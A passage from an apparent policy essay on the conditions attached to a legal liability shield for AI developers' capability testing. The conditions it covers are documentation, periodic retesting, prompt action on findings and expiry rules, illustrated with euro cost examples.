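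One safeguard is to require complete records of the method. The audit rules in *Frontier AI Auditing* would let another auditor reproduce the approach, and testers could register their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. This would make it harder for a developer to stop testing just as the scores became worrying. Records can also help prove a developer's fault, which gives it a reason to write little down. The shield should therefore not apply where important records are missing. The extra work should be modest, since *Catastrophic Liability* describes full documentation of tests as already accepted practice for developers of the most capable models.

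The developer could also have to retest the model at set intervals. Two tests that each miss the capability 25% of the time will both miss it only 6.25% of the time if their errors are independent. But a developer learns little by repeating a test that would miss the capability for the same reason each time, so each retest should use the methods available at that time. A natural choice is six months, the EU Code's usual interval for updating the Model Reports of the most capable models.

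A shield should end if the developer doesn't act promptly on a later finding. *First, Do No Harm* (2023) proposes limited protection and time to fix the problem if a review finds that the documented development process was sound. In the example, restricting the model costs €50 million and ignoring a finding risks the full €250 million fine, so the developer will act if it thinks the chance of that fine is above 20%. The deadline for acting should include a short period for checking the result. The shield should also cover problems that the developer finds and reports itself, because otherwise it will have little reason to look for them.

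An expiry date would limit the damage from an outdated code even if nobody reported a finding. A fixed date is easy to apply, but a better method may appear the day after a developer's shield is renewed. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. For a capability test, an assumption might be that no published technique finds the capability with ten times the original budget. This rule tracks the technology more closely, but developers and authorities may disagree about whether an assumption has failed. A shield could end on a fixed date or when an important assumption fails, whichever comes first.

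Every condition makes the shield more expensive to keep. In the example, a developer that would otherwise have no protection should accept conditions costing up to €4.5 million in return for a full shield. In the EU, where careful testing is already a defence, it would accept conditions costing up to about €2.9 million if it knew exactly how much testing counted as careful.
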